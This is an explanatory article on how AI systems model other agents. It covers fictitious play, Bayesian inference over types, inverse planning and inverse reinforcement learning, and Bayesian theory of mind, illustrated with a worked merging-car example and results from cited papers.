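# Modelling other agents: how AI systems predict others, and how far inferred intentions can be trusted

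## What it means to model another agent

Agent modelling means predicting what another decision-maker will do, or inferring what it wants or believes, from what it has done so far. The decision-maker may be a person, a firm, a robot or a program. Drivers do this at junctions, and poker players do it during a game. Much of the early work on it in artificial intelligence concerned chess and similar games, which is why many researchers still say "opponent modelling" even when the agents aren't competing.

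The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model as a function that takes part of the observed history of an interaction and returns a prediction about the other agent: its next action, a label such as "aggressive", or its current goal or plan. Anything an agent uses this way counts as a model of another agent, from a tally of past moves to a large neural network.

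### The vocabulary, and a merging car

An agent is anything that observes a situation and picks an action. Its policy, which game theorists call a "strategy", gives the probability of each action in each situation. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. Payoffs cover more than money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* lists winning and feeling guilty among the consequences a player may care about.

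Now take a car that may merge in front of another. If the other driver yields, merging gains 1, say a little saved time. If the other driver does not yield, merging loses 100. Waiting gives 0. Write p for the probability that the other driver yields. On average, merging is worth

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−100) = 101p − 100,

which is above zero only when p exceeds 100/101, about 0.990. The best response is the action with the highest expected payoff given a prediction of what the others will do, so here the best response is to merge above that threshold and to wait below it.

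Suppose the software in the merging car estimates p at 0.995. It then calculates that merging is worth +0.495, so the car merges. If the true probability is 0.95, merging is actually worth −4.05, and an error of 4.5 percentage points has made the car merge when it should have waited.

The effect of such an error depends on the payoffs. With a gain of G and a loss of L, the threshold is L/(G + L). If the loss from a failed merge were only 1, the threshold would be 0.5. Merging would then be the better choice at both 0.995 and 0.95, so the same error would not change the decision.

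The example has only one decision and one other driver, whose policy stays the same whatever the merging car does. In most interactions, the others are also predicting and adjusting. Game theory's usual answer is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to all the rest. But the Encyclopedia.com entry *Game Theory* points out that a best reply to one combination of opponents' strategies may do badly against another. In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time. No opponent can beat that on average. But against someone who plays rock every round, it only breaks even on average, while paper would win every time. An agent model is useful in cases like this, where the others are doing something that a better-informed player could exploit.

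### From history to action and back

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) describes how a prediction leads to a result in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two actions. The seeker gains by matching the other player's action, and the hider gains by avoiding it. The agent uses the history of both players' actions and the resulting payoffs to forecast the probability of each action the other player might take next. The forecast implies a best response, and the agent then acts. The two players' actions together determine the payoff, and the actions and payoff become part of the history used for the next forecast.

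The merging car follows the same loop. Its sensors log the other car's speed and distance, and its software estimates p from the log and compares the estimate with 0.990. The car then merges or waits, and the log grows by one encounter. Errors can occur at every step.

The history of the other agent's actions may be incomplete. Chess players see every move, but poker players cannot see each other's cards, and in robot soccer, as Albrecht and Stone describe, a player may have to infer a pass from how the ball and the other players moved. A car's sensors detect that the vehicle behind is slowing down, but concluding that it is yielding requires interpretation.

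A forecast can be bad even when it is based on a complete history. There may be too few observations, the other agent may have changed its behaviour, or the model may leave out whatever the agent is responding to. Albrecht and Stone warn that predictions can be very unreliable if the modeller doesn't know the relevant factors and can't reconstruct them from the history. For example, a driver who yields except when late for work will seem to behave randomly if the model doesn't account for lateness.

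Choosing the best response to a forecast requires the right payoffs as well as the right probabilities. If the software assigns a failed merge a loss of 10 when the true loss is 100, its threshold for merging falls to 10/11, about 0.909. The car will then merge at an estimated probability of 0.95 when it should wait, even if that estimate is accurate.

An agent can also predict another agent well and not act on the prediction, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap". Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, found this in several open language models. They had each model play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, and in a separate prompt asked it to predict that opponent's next move. The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters predicted correctly 96.8% of the time. Its play still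 fell short of the best possible by 0.97 points a round, when a player choosing at random falls short by 1. Acting on its own predictions would have cut the shortfall to about 0.05. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current systems, but other agents could have the same gap.

In the last link, from action to new history, an agent's actions determine what it gets to see. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) proves that a modelling method converges to the opponent's true policy if the agent keeps collecting observations that identify that policy. Playing the best response to the current model does not guarantee such observations. A car whose software puts p at 0.9 always waits instead of merging, so it never finds out whether the other driver would have yielded, and its estimate can stay wrong indefinitely. A car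 whose estimate is too high merges and collects the observations that would correct it, with a penalty of 100 for each driver who does not yield.

### Prediction, intention and result

Predicting an action, inferring the intention behind it and getting a good result are different skills, and a system can have any one of them without the others. People often treat them as one skill, and much of the confusion about what AI systems can do comes from taking evidence for one as evidence for another.

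Riemer and colleagues' players predicted well without getting good results, but an agent can also get good results from inaccurate predictions. In the hide-and-seek game, every forecast above 0.5 leads to the same move, so if the other player's true probability is 0.6, a player who forecasts 0.99 does exactly as well as one who forecasts 0.6. Xie and colleagues conclude that better play is evidence of adaptation but does not by itself show an accurate model of the opponent. The merging car can even choose correctly without any information about drivers. If its software assumes p is 0.5 for every driver, it waits, which is correct when the true value is 0.95.

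A more accurate prediction can even lead to a lower payoff. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) study a ranger who predicts where the elephants are and commits to a patrol, against poachers who know where the elephants are and respond to the patrol. They prove that in some games of this kind the closer of two predictions produces the lower payoff, and that in others even predicting the exact truth does not produce the highest payoff. Part of the reason is that a small shift in the ranger's patrol can switch the poachers' best response to a different target, much like the abrupt change that the merging car faces at 0.990. For one class of games, they show that strategies near such a switching point become more common as the number of available actions grows, with a lower bound on their share that rises towards about half of all strategies. However,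 the ranger is predicting a state of the world, not another agent's action, and a proof that such games exist does not show how often they occur in practice.

Intention needs more care because others see only an agent's actions. Here, an intention is the goal an agent is acting to bring about. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) notes that there is no universally accepted definition and offers one with a usable test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intended to collect it. He would still burn the garage if the car were going to be destroyed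 anyway, so destroying the car was a side effect.

The same test distinguishes between two drivers who each slow down, opening a gap that a merging car can use. The first slows to let the car in, and would have kept her speed if the gap had been certain to appear anyway. The second is braking for an exit and would have slowed regardless of the gap. A model that predicts "the car behind will slow" is right about both drivers here, but it will be wrong about the second at a later merge with no exit, where only the first slows again.

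Ward and colleagues' full definition of intention uses sets of outcomes because agents often act for several reasons at once, none of which would have been enough alone. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. In their example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car out of nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him by running over that pedestrian. An observer therefore has to infer both beliefs and intentions from the same limited set of actions.

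Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and use them in prediction. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, distinguishes it from ordinary prediction by its ability to explain behaviour. A system that extrapolates a vehicle's path can predict where it will go but can't explain why. He argues that such explanations should help most in rare situations, where there is little past behaviour to extrapolate from, but he leaves open how a theory of mind built from observation could make up for missing observations. Riemer and colleagues, however, see no practical need for an explicit model of another mind if an agent predicts and adapts well without one. That seems right for an opponent who always plays rock, but less clearly so for a driver braking for an exit.

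### Scoring a forecast

A single outcome cannot show that a probability was wrong. If the forecast gave a 0.95 probability that a driver would yield and the driver did not, that may have been the one time in twenty. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. When researchers have programmed the other agent, and so know its true probabilities, they can compare the forecasts with those instead. The result is then usually called mean squared error. "Forecast error" covers both measures, and lower is better.

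The two versions use different scales. A perfect forecaster scores 0 against true probabilities but averages above 0 against outcomes, because outcomes are partly random. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2025) calculates that a perfect forecast of an event with probability q has an expected score of q − q². That is 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.0475 for a driver who yields 95% of the time. Scores from different sets of events are therefore not comparable. In Hoessly's simulations, a forecaster of osteoporosis who is always about ten percentage points too high scores 0.064, which is better than the 0.168 scored by a perfect forecaster of smoking.

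A raw score therefore means very little without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is a constant guess. Always guessing 0.5 scores exactly 0.25 against outcomes, whatever happens. The base rate, which is the overall frequency of the event, is a harder baseline to beat. If something happens nine times in ten, always guessing 0.9 scores 0.09. Against true probabilities, a constant guess has no fixed score, so researchers have to recompute it on the same decisions.

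Without a constant forecast for comparison, failure can look like progress. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, on examples of good play. Its forecast error on six short recorded matches fell from 0.168 to 0.131, but always forecasting 0.5 gave an error of only 0.052 on the same decisions.

A forecast can score well against a good yardstick and still lead to a bad decision, as the merging car shows. Hoessly derives that a forecast which misses the true probability by e adds only e² to the expected score. For a forecast of 0.995 and a true probability of 0.95, that is 0.045², or about 0.002. The bad forecast scores 0.0495 on average and the perfect one 0.0475, both far better than the constant forecast's 0.25. Only comparison with the base rate exposes the error, and if encounters are independent, it takes roughly 375 of them before the difference in score is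 two standard errors from zero. Squared error also doesn't distinguish forecasts that are too high from those that are too low. A forecast of 0.905 gets the same expected score as 0.995, but with 0.905 the car correctly waits, while with 0.995 it merges at an average loss of 4.05.

Evidence on how well agents perform along this chain comes from mathematical theory and simulation, experiments with people, tests of language models, experiments with groups of AI agents, and records of systems in use, including crashes. In theory and simulation, researchers write the other agent's policy and can check a forecast against it, but on a real road they can check the forecast only against what the driver did.

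## Theory: predicting actions from past actions

### Counting

The simplest way to predict what an agent will do is to count what it has done. Fictitious play, which Brown published in 1951, uses this method. After each round, a player updates a tally of the opponent's moves and divides each move's count by the number of rounds to get its predicted probability. The player then chooses the best response to those probabilities. If an opponent at rock, paper, scissors has played rock six times, paper three times and scissors once, the predicted probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, rock is worth 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, paper 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and scissors 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, so the player chooses paper.

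Brown wanted a way to compute equilibria of two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Robinson proved in the same year that if both players follow the rule, the frequencies of their past moves approach an equilibrium. This can take a very long time. Distance from equilibrium is usually measured by the duality gap, the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses against each other's frequencies. The gap is zero at equilibrium. With ten moves each, Robinson's proof leaves open that halving the gap could take 2¹⁸ (about 262,000) times as many rounds. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that four times as many would be enough.

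Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found the first exception, but it depended on breaking ties between equally good moves in the most harmful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a ten-move game with no ties after the first round in which halving the gap takes eight times as many rounds. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, showed that the slowdown has no limit by constructing, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game in which halving the gap takes 2ᵏ times as many rounds. For k = 8, the factor is 256 and the game has 76 moves per player. These games are contrived, and Karlin's rate does hold for rock, paper, scissors when both players start the same way.

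Even there, only the averages converge. Abernethy and colleagues describe two players using fictitious play who, from one particular start, cycle through the three moves in runs that grow by three rounds with every cycle. By the hundredth cycle, about 47,000 rounds in, each player repeats a move more than 300 times before switching. Throughout, both players' tallies stay at almost exactly a third for each move. The tallies are an excellent estimate of the equilibrium but a far worse prediction of the next move than "the same as last time", which would be wrong about once in 300 rounds.

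Outside zero-sum games, the averages may not converge either. *On the convergence of fictitious play algorithm in repeated games* (2024) sets out the payoffs for a counterexample that Lloyd Shapley gave in 1964, in which each player has three moves. The row player gets 1 for matching the column player's number, and the column player gets 1 for choosing the next number up from the row player's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise, they get nothing. In the only equilibrium, both players choose at random. Under fictitious play, they start at (1, 1), and the column player moves to 2. Once the row player has counted enough 2s, it also switches to 2. The column player then moves to 3, and play continues in this way, cycling through six combinations.

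Shapley showed that each stay lasts longer than the one before, by a growing amount, so the frequencies never settle. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reports a simulation from his fixed start that produced the same cycle, with stays that grow exponentially. It proposes random starting points as the remedy. But Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, describe the cycle as robust, because play that begins near the equilibrium spirals away from it. The players' combined payoff is 1 a round on the cycle, where every combination gives one player 1 and the other 0, compared with 2/3 at equilibrium.

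Shapley's players cycle because each assumes the other acts with fixed probabilities when the other is reacting. The same assumption causes losses even if the other agent changes its behaviour only once. Suppose that a driver has yielded in 995 of 1,000 encounters and the merging car's software uses that frequency as its prediction. Merging every time would have earned 995 − 500 = 495, and the frequency stays above the merging threshold for exactly as long as this running total stays above zero. If the driver now stops yielding altogether, the car makes five failed merges before it starts to wait. If he instead yields 95% of the time, it merges about 122 more times, at an average loss of 4.05. In both cases it loses roughly the whole 495. With an equally good record ten times as long, it would lose ten times as much.

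The standard way to reduce the lag is to give recent observations more weight, as in a poker program that Albrecht and Stone describe. But the estimate can then overreact to a rare event. If each observation's weight shrinks by 10% per encounter, one refusal after a long run of yields lowers the estimated chance of yielding to 0.9. The car then waits, even if the driver yields 99.5% of the time and this was the one refusal in 200. Anticipatory fictitious play, which *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026) lists among recent variants, also tries to reduce the lag. Each player responds to the past record together with the move that fictitious play would have the opponent make next. This helps only against an opponent who is following fictitious play.

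A model can also keep separate counts for different circumstances, such as one tally of what the driver does in rain and another for dry roads. Albrecht and Stone point out that the number of tallies grows exponentially with the number of past encounters considered. If the prediction depends on the last five encounters and each has four possible outcomes, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 tallies, and with a threshold of 0.990 each needs a hundred or more observations before it is useful.

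### Choosing from a list

An agent that cannot wait for thousands of observations can start from a list of types, each a complete policy that the other agent might be following. Experts may write the list, or researchers may extract it from records of earlier encounters. The agent assigns each type a starting probability, the prior, and updates it by Bayes' rule after every observed action:

new belief in a type = (old belief × probability that the type gave to the action) ÷ (sum of the same product over all types).

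The prediction for the next action is the average of the types' predictions, weighted by belief.

Suppose the merging car's list has two types of driver. A courteous driver yields with probability 0.995 and an assertive one with probability 0.5, and each type has a prior probability of 0.5. The car is eighth in line on a slip road and observes the same driver let in the cars ahead of it, one after another. After one yield, the probability that he is courteous is 0.5 × 0.995 ÷ (0.5 × 0.995 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.666. The later rows repeat the calculation.

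| Yields seen | Belief in "courteous" | Predicted probability of a yield | Average value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.748 | −24.5 |
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.829 | −16.2 |
| 3 | 0.887 | 0.939 | −5.1 |
| 6 | 0.984 | 0.987 | −0.3 |
| 7 | 0.992 | 0.991 | +0.1 |

At the seventh yield, the prediction passes 0.990 and merging first looks worthwhile. A single refusal at this point would cut the belief in "courteous" to 0.553 and the prediction to 0.774, so the car would wait.

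Seven observations are very little evidence that someone yields 99.1% of the time. Most of the confidence comes from the list, which contains no yield rate between 0.5 and 0.995. A driver who yields 95% of the time has a 0.70 probability of letting seven cars in. Adding him to the list with an equal share of the prior lowers the prediction after seven yields to 0.974, which is too low for merging to be worthwhile. The car would then have to see 46 yields in a row before merging looked worthwhile.

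Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, worked out when such beliefs become correct. Their main result, which extends a 1993 theorem by Kalai and Lehrer, assumes that the other agent keeps one type throughout, that this type is on the list, and that every type starts with a probability above zero. Then for any margin of error, say 1%, there is a point after which the probability the agent assigns to any possible course of future play is within that margin of the true probability. The theorem puts no limit on how long it takes to reach that point.

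It also guarantees correct predictions without guaranteeing that the agent learns its partner's type. Two types of partner might both cooperate for as long as the agent does, and differ only in how readily they turn permanently hostile once it stops. An agent that always cooperates predicts both perfectly but never learns which one it has.

Bayes' rule can also fail when the other player's type isn't fixed. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other player redraws its type every round, and one type always plays A while the other always plays B. Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the first B reduces the belief in "always A" to zero, and the first A does the same to "always B". The formula then divides zero by zero. Albrecht and colleagues show that adding the probabilities instead solves this case, but adding is guaranteed to work only if the types end up acting predictably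 and differently from one another. It would not help with the merging car, because each yield would add 0.995 to the score for "courteous" and 0.5 to the score for the other type, so the belief in "courteous" would stay at 0.666 however often the driver yielded.

The prior can have lasting effects even when the method soon reaches correct beliefs. Albrecht and colleagues tested their method on 78 small repeated games, using a list of ten types that always included the true one. It often identified the true type within three to five rounds. The choice of prior still changed long-run average payoffs, because it changed the opening moves, and the other player had already adapted to those moves by the time the beliefs were correct.

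### The missing type

Now suppose the driver on the main road is neither courteous nor assertive. He slowed because there was a queue ahead of him, and seven cars used the gap. The queue has cleared, and he now yields with probability 0.6. The software still predicts that he will yield with probability 0.991, so it calculates an expected value of +0.1 for merging. The true expected value is 101 × 0.6 − 100 = −39.4, because the merge fails four times in ten.

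The calculation cannot show whether the right type is on the list. The beliefs always add up to 1 over the list, so evidence against one type counts as evidence for another, even when both are wrong. If the car kept watching this driver, his refusals would soon push its belief in "assertive" close to 1. That belief would also be false, though it would at least make the car wait. As Albrecht and colleagues write, beliefs over types "are no measure of truth"; they only rank the candidates on the list.

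Adding a type who yields with probability 0.6, queue or no queue, barely helps, since it only delays the mistaken merge from the seventh yield to the tenth. The list needs a type who always yields in a queue and yields with probability 0.6 otherwise. With that type added at equal prior weight, the prediction after seven yields is about 0.79 once the queue has cleared, and the car waits. More yields in the queue would not change this, because this type and a courteous driver both yield there almost every time. The method allows such a type, since a type can be any rule that turns the history into probabilities, but someone has to think of it and the software has to record the queue.

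An agent can still make good decisions when its list of types is wrong. Albrecht and colleagues give a toy example where the agent must choose the same action as another player, who alternates between left and right, starting with left. Suppose the list contains only "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both types are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict the second move, so the agent succeeds by then. If the only type on the list is "right, left, right, left", the agent picks the opposite action every time and keeps expecting the next attempt to work. They prove that wrong types do not lower the chance of finishing a task, or increase the time it takes, if they lead the agent through equivalent situations with the same probabilities as the true types would. The agent can't check this in advance because it doesn't know the true types.

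In practice the list may only need to contain types close to the true ones. Albrecht and Stone report that an agent in a simulated pursuit game, where several agents hunt a target on a grid, could do well without the true types if the list included similar ones. Another safeguard is to include a type that learns, so that the agent can shift its belief to that type when the fixed ones keep predicting badly. A running tally is one such type, and for the driver in the queue it would have stood at seven out of seven.

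An agent can also test its hypothesis directly. The method of Albrecht and colleagues generates the actions that the hypothesised type would have produced, scores them alongside the real ones, and rejects the type if the real actions look too unusual. In simulations of 10,000 steps with players who acted at random, most versions of the test were right nearly all the time, whether the hypothesis was true or false. When the players reacted to each other, results were mixed. The test often failed to reject a false hypothesis because the agent's own play never led into the situations where the hypothesis was wrong. The test was more accurate when the agent acted at random. In the slip road example, the test would have found nothing unusual, since a truly courteous driver lets in seven cars 97% of the time.

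### Learned models

Instead of writing the list of types themselves, researchers can train a neural network on the behaviour of many agents. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early system of this kind, DRON. It has one network that takes in the state of the game and another that takes in a summary of the opponent's conduct, such as how often it has made each kind of move. Together they estimate the expected reward of each available action. In one version, several expert networks each make an estimate and the opponent network sets the weight of each estimate, so the experts are close to a learned list of types. The basic system learns only from reward and never predicts the opponent's action.

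They tested it on a simple soccer game on a six-by-nine grid, where the reward was 1 for scoring a goal and -1 for conceding one. The opponent attacked in some games and defended in others, at random. The table gives average rewards for two versions of DRON and for three ordinary networks with no separate opponent model.

| System | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, attacker only in training | 0.897 | 0.480 |
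| Ordinary network, defender only in training | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Ordinary network, both in training | 0.811 | 0.498 |
| DRON, two networks joined | 0.875 | 0.493 |
| DRON, weighted experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

Training against both opponents made the ordinary network worse against the attacker, and the opponent model recovered most of that loss. It gained nothing against the defender. Training DRON to predict the opponent's action as well helped one version slightly and did not help the other. The second row shows the effect of leaving a type out of training, as a network trained only against the defender lost to the attacker on average. DRON was trained against both types, and the soccer experiment did not test it against a third.

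Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained a network called ToMnet to model agents it had not encountered before. A "character net" turns each past episode of an agent's behaviour into a list of numbers and adds these lists together to form a compact description of the agent. A "mental state net" similarly encodes the episode in progress. A "prediction net" combines both descriptions with the current situation and outputs probabilities for the next action, among other things. In training, ToMnet receives a few episodes from each of many agents and predicts what each agent will do in a new setting. It learns a prior from what the agents have in common, and learns to adjust quickly to an individual.

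Their simplest experiment makes the role of that prior visible. The agents moved around small grids with five possible actions, and each had its own fixed probabilities, whatever the situation. In some populations nearly every agent had one favourite action, and in others the probabilities were more even. ToMnet trained on 1,000 agents from one population, with up to ten observed actions from each. Its predictions came close to those of the best possible Bayesian calculation, which here is a form of counting:

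predicted probability of an action = (times seen + α) ÷ (total observations + 5α).

The number α is small if agents in the population have strong favourites. After one observed step to the left, the formula gives a probability of 0.96 that the agent will go left again if α = 0.01, but 0.25 if α = 3, which describes a population with more even habits. A network that has learned the first population and is then applied to an agent from the second will therefore predict 0.96 when the correct probability averages 0.25. Rabinowitz and colleagues tested such mismatches and found that ToMnet's errors followed those implied by the Bayesian formula. When trained on a mixture of populations, ToMnet learned to infer an agent's population as well as its individual habits, but only for populations in the mixture. Missing types are still a problem here, and they are harder to spot because there is no written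 list of types to inspect.

In later experiments in the same paper, ToMnet inferred the goals of agents that planned their routes and predicted the actions of agents that had learned by trial and error. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that a successor, ToMnet+, predicted where an agent wanted to go with over 80% accuracy. How impressive that is depends on how many destinations there were. More recently, Xie and colleagues used a pretrained language model as the predictor in their hide-and-seek experiments.

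ToMnet's input also included the whole grid, even the parts the agent could not see, and every action. Few real observers have this advantage. A network that learned from a merging car's sensor logs would have only the data the sensors picked up. If the sensors missed the queue ahead, the logs of the courteous driver and the queuing driver would look the same up to the moment of merging, and more logs of the same kind would not help the network tell them apart.

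## Theory: inferring goals and beliefs

### Working backwards from actions

Inverse planning starts from a list of goals instead of a list of complete policies. For each goal, the observer works out the policy an agent with that goal would plan, then uses Bayes' rule to infer which goal best explains the observed actions. Because the policies follow from the goals, the method can predict behaviour in situations with no past record. For example, an observer who knows that a driver wants the next exit can predict that she will move into the exit lane, even on a road where nobody has seen her drive.

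Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, applied the method to small figures moving through mazes. Until a figure reaches its goal, moving one step straight or standing still adds a penalty of 1, and moving one step diagonally adds about 1.41. The value of a step is minus the total penalty for taking it and then following the route with the lowest penalty to the goal.

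A perfect planner would always take the step with the highest value. Real agents make mistakes, so observers usually assume Boltzmann rationality, which makes better actions exponentially more likely:

probability of an action = exp(β × value of the action) ÷ (sum of exp(β × value) over all available actions).

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent chooses well. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β rises the probability of the best action approaches 1. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) cites a derivation by Ortega and Braun in which this rule is the best policy for an agent that starts with no preference among actions and can do only a limited amount of work, set by β, to find out which are good.

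The observer then applies Bayes' rule as before, with goals in place of types. The result is the posterior, the belief in each goal after seeing the actions:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) ÷ (sum of the same product over all goals).

P(goal) is the prior, and P(actions | goal) is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of the observed steps.

Suppose the driver on the main road wants either to let the merging car in or to go first, and the car's software assigns each goal a prior probability of 0.5. She can ease off or keep her speed. Easing off scores 1 higher than keeping her speed if she wants to let the car in, and 1 lower if she wants to go first. She eases off. With β = 1, the probability of her doing this is e ÷ (e + 1) = 0.73 if she wants to let the car in and 0.27 if she wants to go first. Because the priors are equal, the posterior for "let the car in" is also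 0.73. With β = 5, the two probabilities are 0.993 and 0.007, and the posterior is 0.993.

Both calculations use the same observation, so the extra confidence comes entirely from the assumption about how reliably she chooses, and it is enough to change the car's decision. If she yields whenever that is her goal and never otherwise, merging has an expected value of −26.2 at a posterior of 0.73 and +0.3 at 0.993. The car merges if its designers set β above about 4.6 and otherwise waits.

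A high β has the same effect as extra observations. At β = 1, the software would need five such steps to reach 0.993, so setting β to 5 makes it treat one step as five. Even five real steps may be weaker evidence than they seem, because the calculation multiplies their probabilities as if each mistake were independent. The driver in the queue, for example, yielded all seven times for the same reason, so his yields were not independent.

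β has meaning only relative to the scale of the payoffs, since the formula uses only the product of β and the payoff. A β of 1 with payoffs in minutes is the same assumption as a β of 1/60 with payoffs in seconds.

### From goals to rewards

Drivers rarely have a single goal. A driver may want to be polite, save time and avoid braking hard, and what she does depends on how she weighs these goals. Inverse reinforcement learning infers those weights. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action, so unlike a list of destinations, it can express trade-offs.

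The Bayesian version, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits to Ramachandran and Amir, uses the same two formulas with reward functions in place of goals. The value of an action is its Q-value, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes the action now and acts optimally afterwards. The observer therefore has to solve a planning problem to score each candidate reward function. There are infinitely many candidates, so Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm takes a random walk through them to collect a sample that approximates the posterior.

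*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes its equivalent of β as the observer's confidence in the demonstrator's ability to choose optimal actions. Observers can also replace the Boltzmann rule. As *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, each model of how the expert chooses gives a different likelihood, so the same demonstrations can lead to different posteriors.

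### When the assumed reliability is wrong

If the driver who wants to go first eases off by mistake, the probability the software assigns to her true goal falls from 0.5 to 0.27 at an assumed β of 1, to 0.007 at 5 and to 0.00005 at 10. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves more generally that, after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward decreases exponentially as the assumed β increases. The posterior also concentrates on fewer reward functions, so the observer's confidence increases along with its error.

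In the same paper's simulations, overestimating β made the inferred rewards worse, while underestimating it did much less harm. The merging car shows a similar asymmetry, partly because of the payoffs. If the true β is 1 and the software assumes 5, the car merges at an average loss of 26.2. If the true β is 5 and the software assumes 1, the car waits and gives up an average gain of 0.3.

A low β is the safer assumption, but it can obscure the fact that the list of goals is incomplete. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who is walking down a street, pauses, and runs back the other way. If the observer's model allows only one fixed destination, it can explain this only as erratic pursuit of that destination, which means a low β. They therefore built two richer models. One allows the goal to change with some probability after any step, so she may have changed her mind. The other allows a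 subgoal on the way, such as posting a letter. These explanations predict different next moves. In the model with changing goals, earlier steps count less towards the inferred goal as the probability of a change rises. At zero, every step counts, and at one, only the latest does.

Some mistakes are systematic rather than random. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and inferred their rewards using either the correct model of the bias or a Boltzmann model. In one example, a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because the other one is too far away to enter the plan. An observer using the Boltzmann model infers that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. No value of β would describe this person properly, because they never consider the distant reward and so aren't rejecting it through random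 error. Across the simulations, using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did.

The assumption also matters in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between two answers from a model, and developers fit a reward function to these choices using the Boltzmann rule. Developers usually use one fixed β for all the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β from case to case and lowering it where the feedback is likely to be unreliable. Some robots similarly adjust β as they watch a person.

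### Adding beliefs

The maze model assumes the agent knows the whole maze, but people often act on false beliefs. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. An observer who assumes Harold knew it was closed can't make sense of the trip. Harold probably wanted a book and believed the library was open.

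To include such cases, they model the agent as solving a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a planning problem in which the agent cannot see the whole situation, so it keeps a probability for each possibility and updates these as it looks around. The observer then infers the agent's beliefs and desires together. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, write the calculation for a single action as a product of four probabilities:

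- the prior probability of the situation, the agent's initial beliefs and its desires;
- the probability of what the agent sees, given the situation;
- the probability of its new beliefs, given what it saw and what it believed before;
- the probability of its action, given its new beliefs and its desires, from the Boltzmann rule.

The observer multiplies these for every combination of situation, beliefs and desires, and divides by the total.

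In their example, a hungry student chooses among three food trucks, Korean, Lebanese and Mexican, which share two parking spots. The student leaves his office and sees the Korean truck in the near spot. He walks past it and around a building until he can see the far spot, where the Lebanese truck is parked. Then he goes back to the Korean truck. He walked further than he needed to reach the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something better around the corner. By going back, he showed that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food most and believed, wrongly, that the Mexican truck was there. The model can therefore infer a desire for something that is not in the scene. A model that assumed the student's beliefs were true would have to treat the detour as noise.

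An observer can also learn about the situation this way. If the observer can't see the far spot, and the student goes around the building and doesn't come back, there is probably a truck there that he likes better than the Korean one. Similarly, a self-driving car could infer from another driver's sudden braking that there is a pedestrian it can't see.

The number of possible combinations of beliefs and desires grows quickly. The 2011 model allows seven values for each truck, which gives 7³ = 343 sets of desires before beliefs are included. Many combinations explain the behaviour equally well. For example, Baker and colleagues point out that Harold may have been almost sure the library was closed but needed the book so badly that he went anyway.

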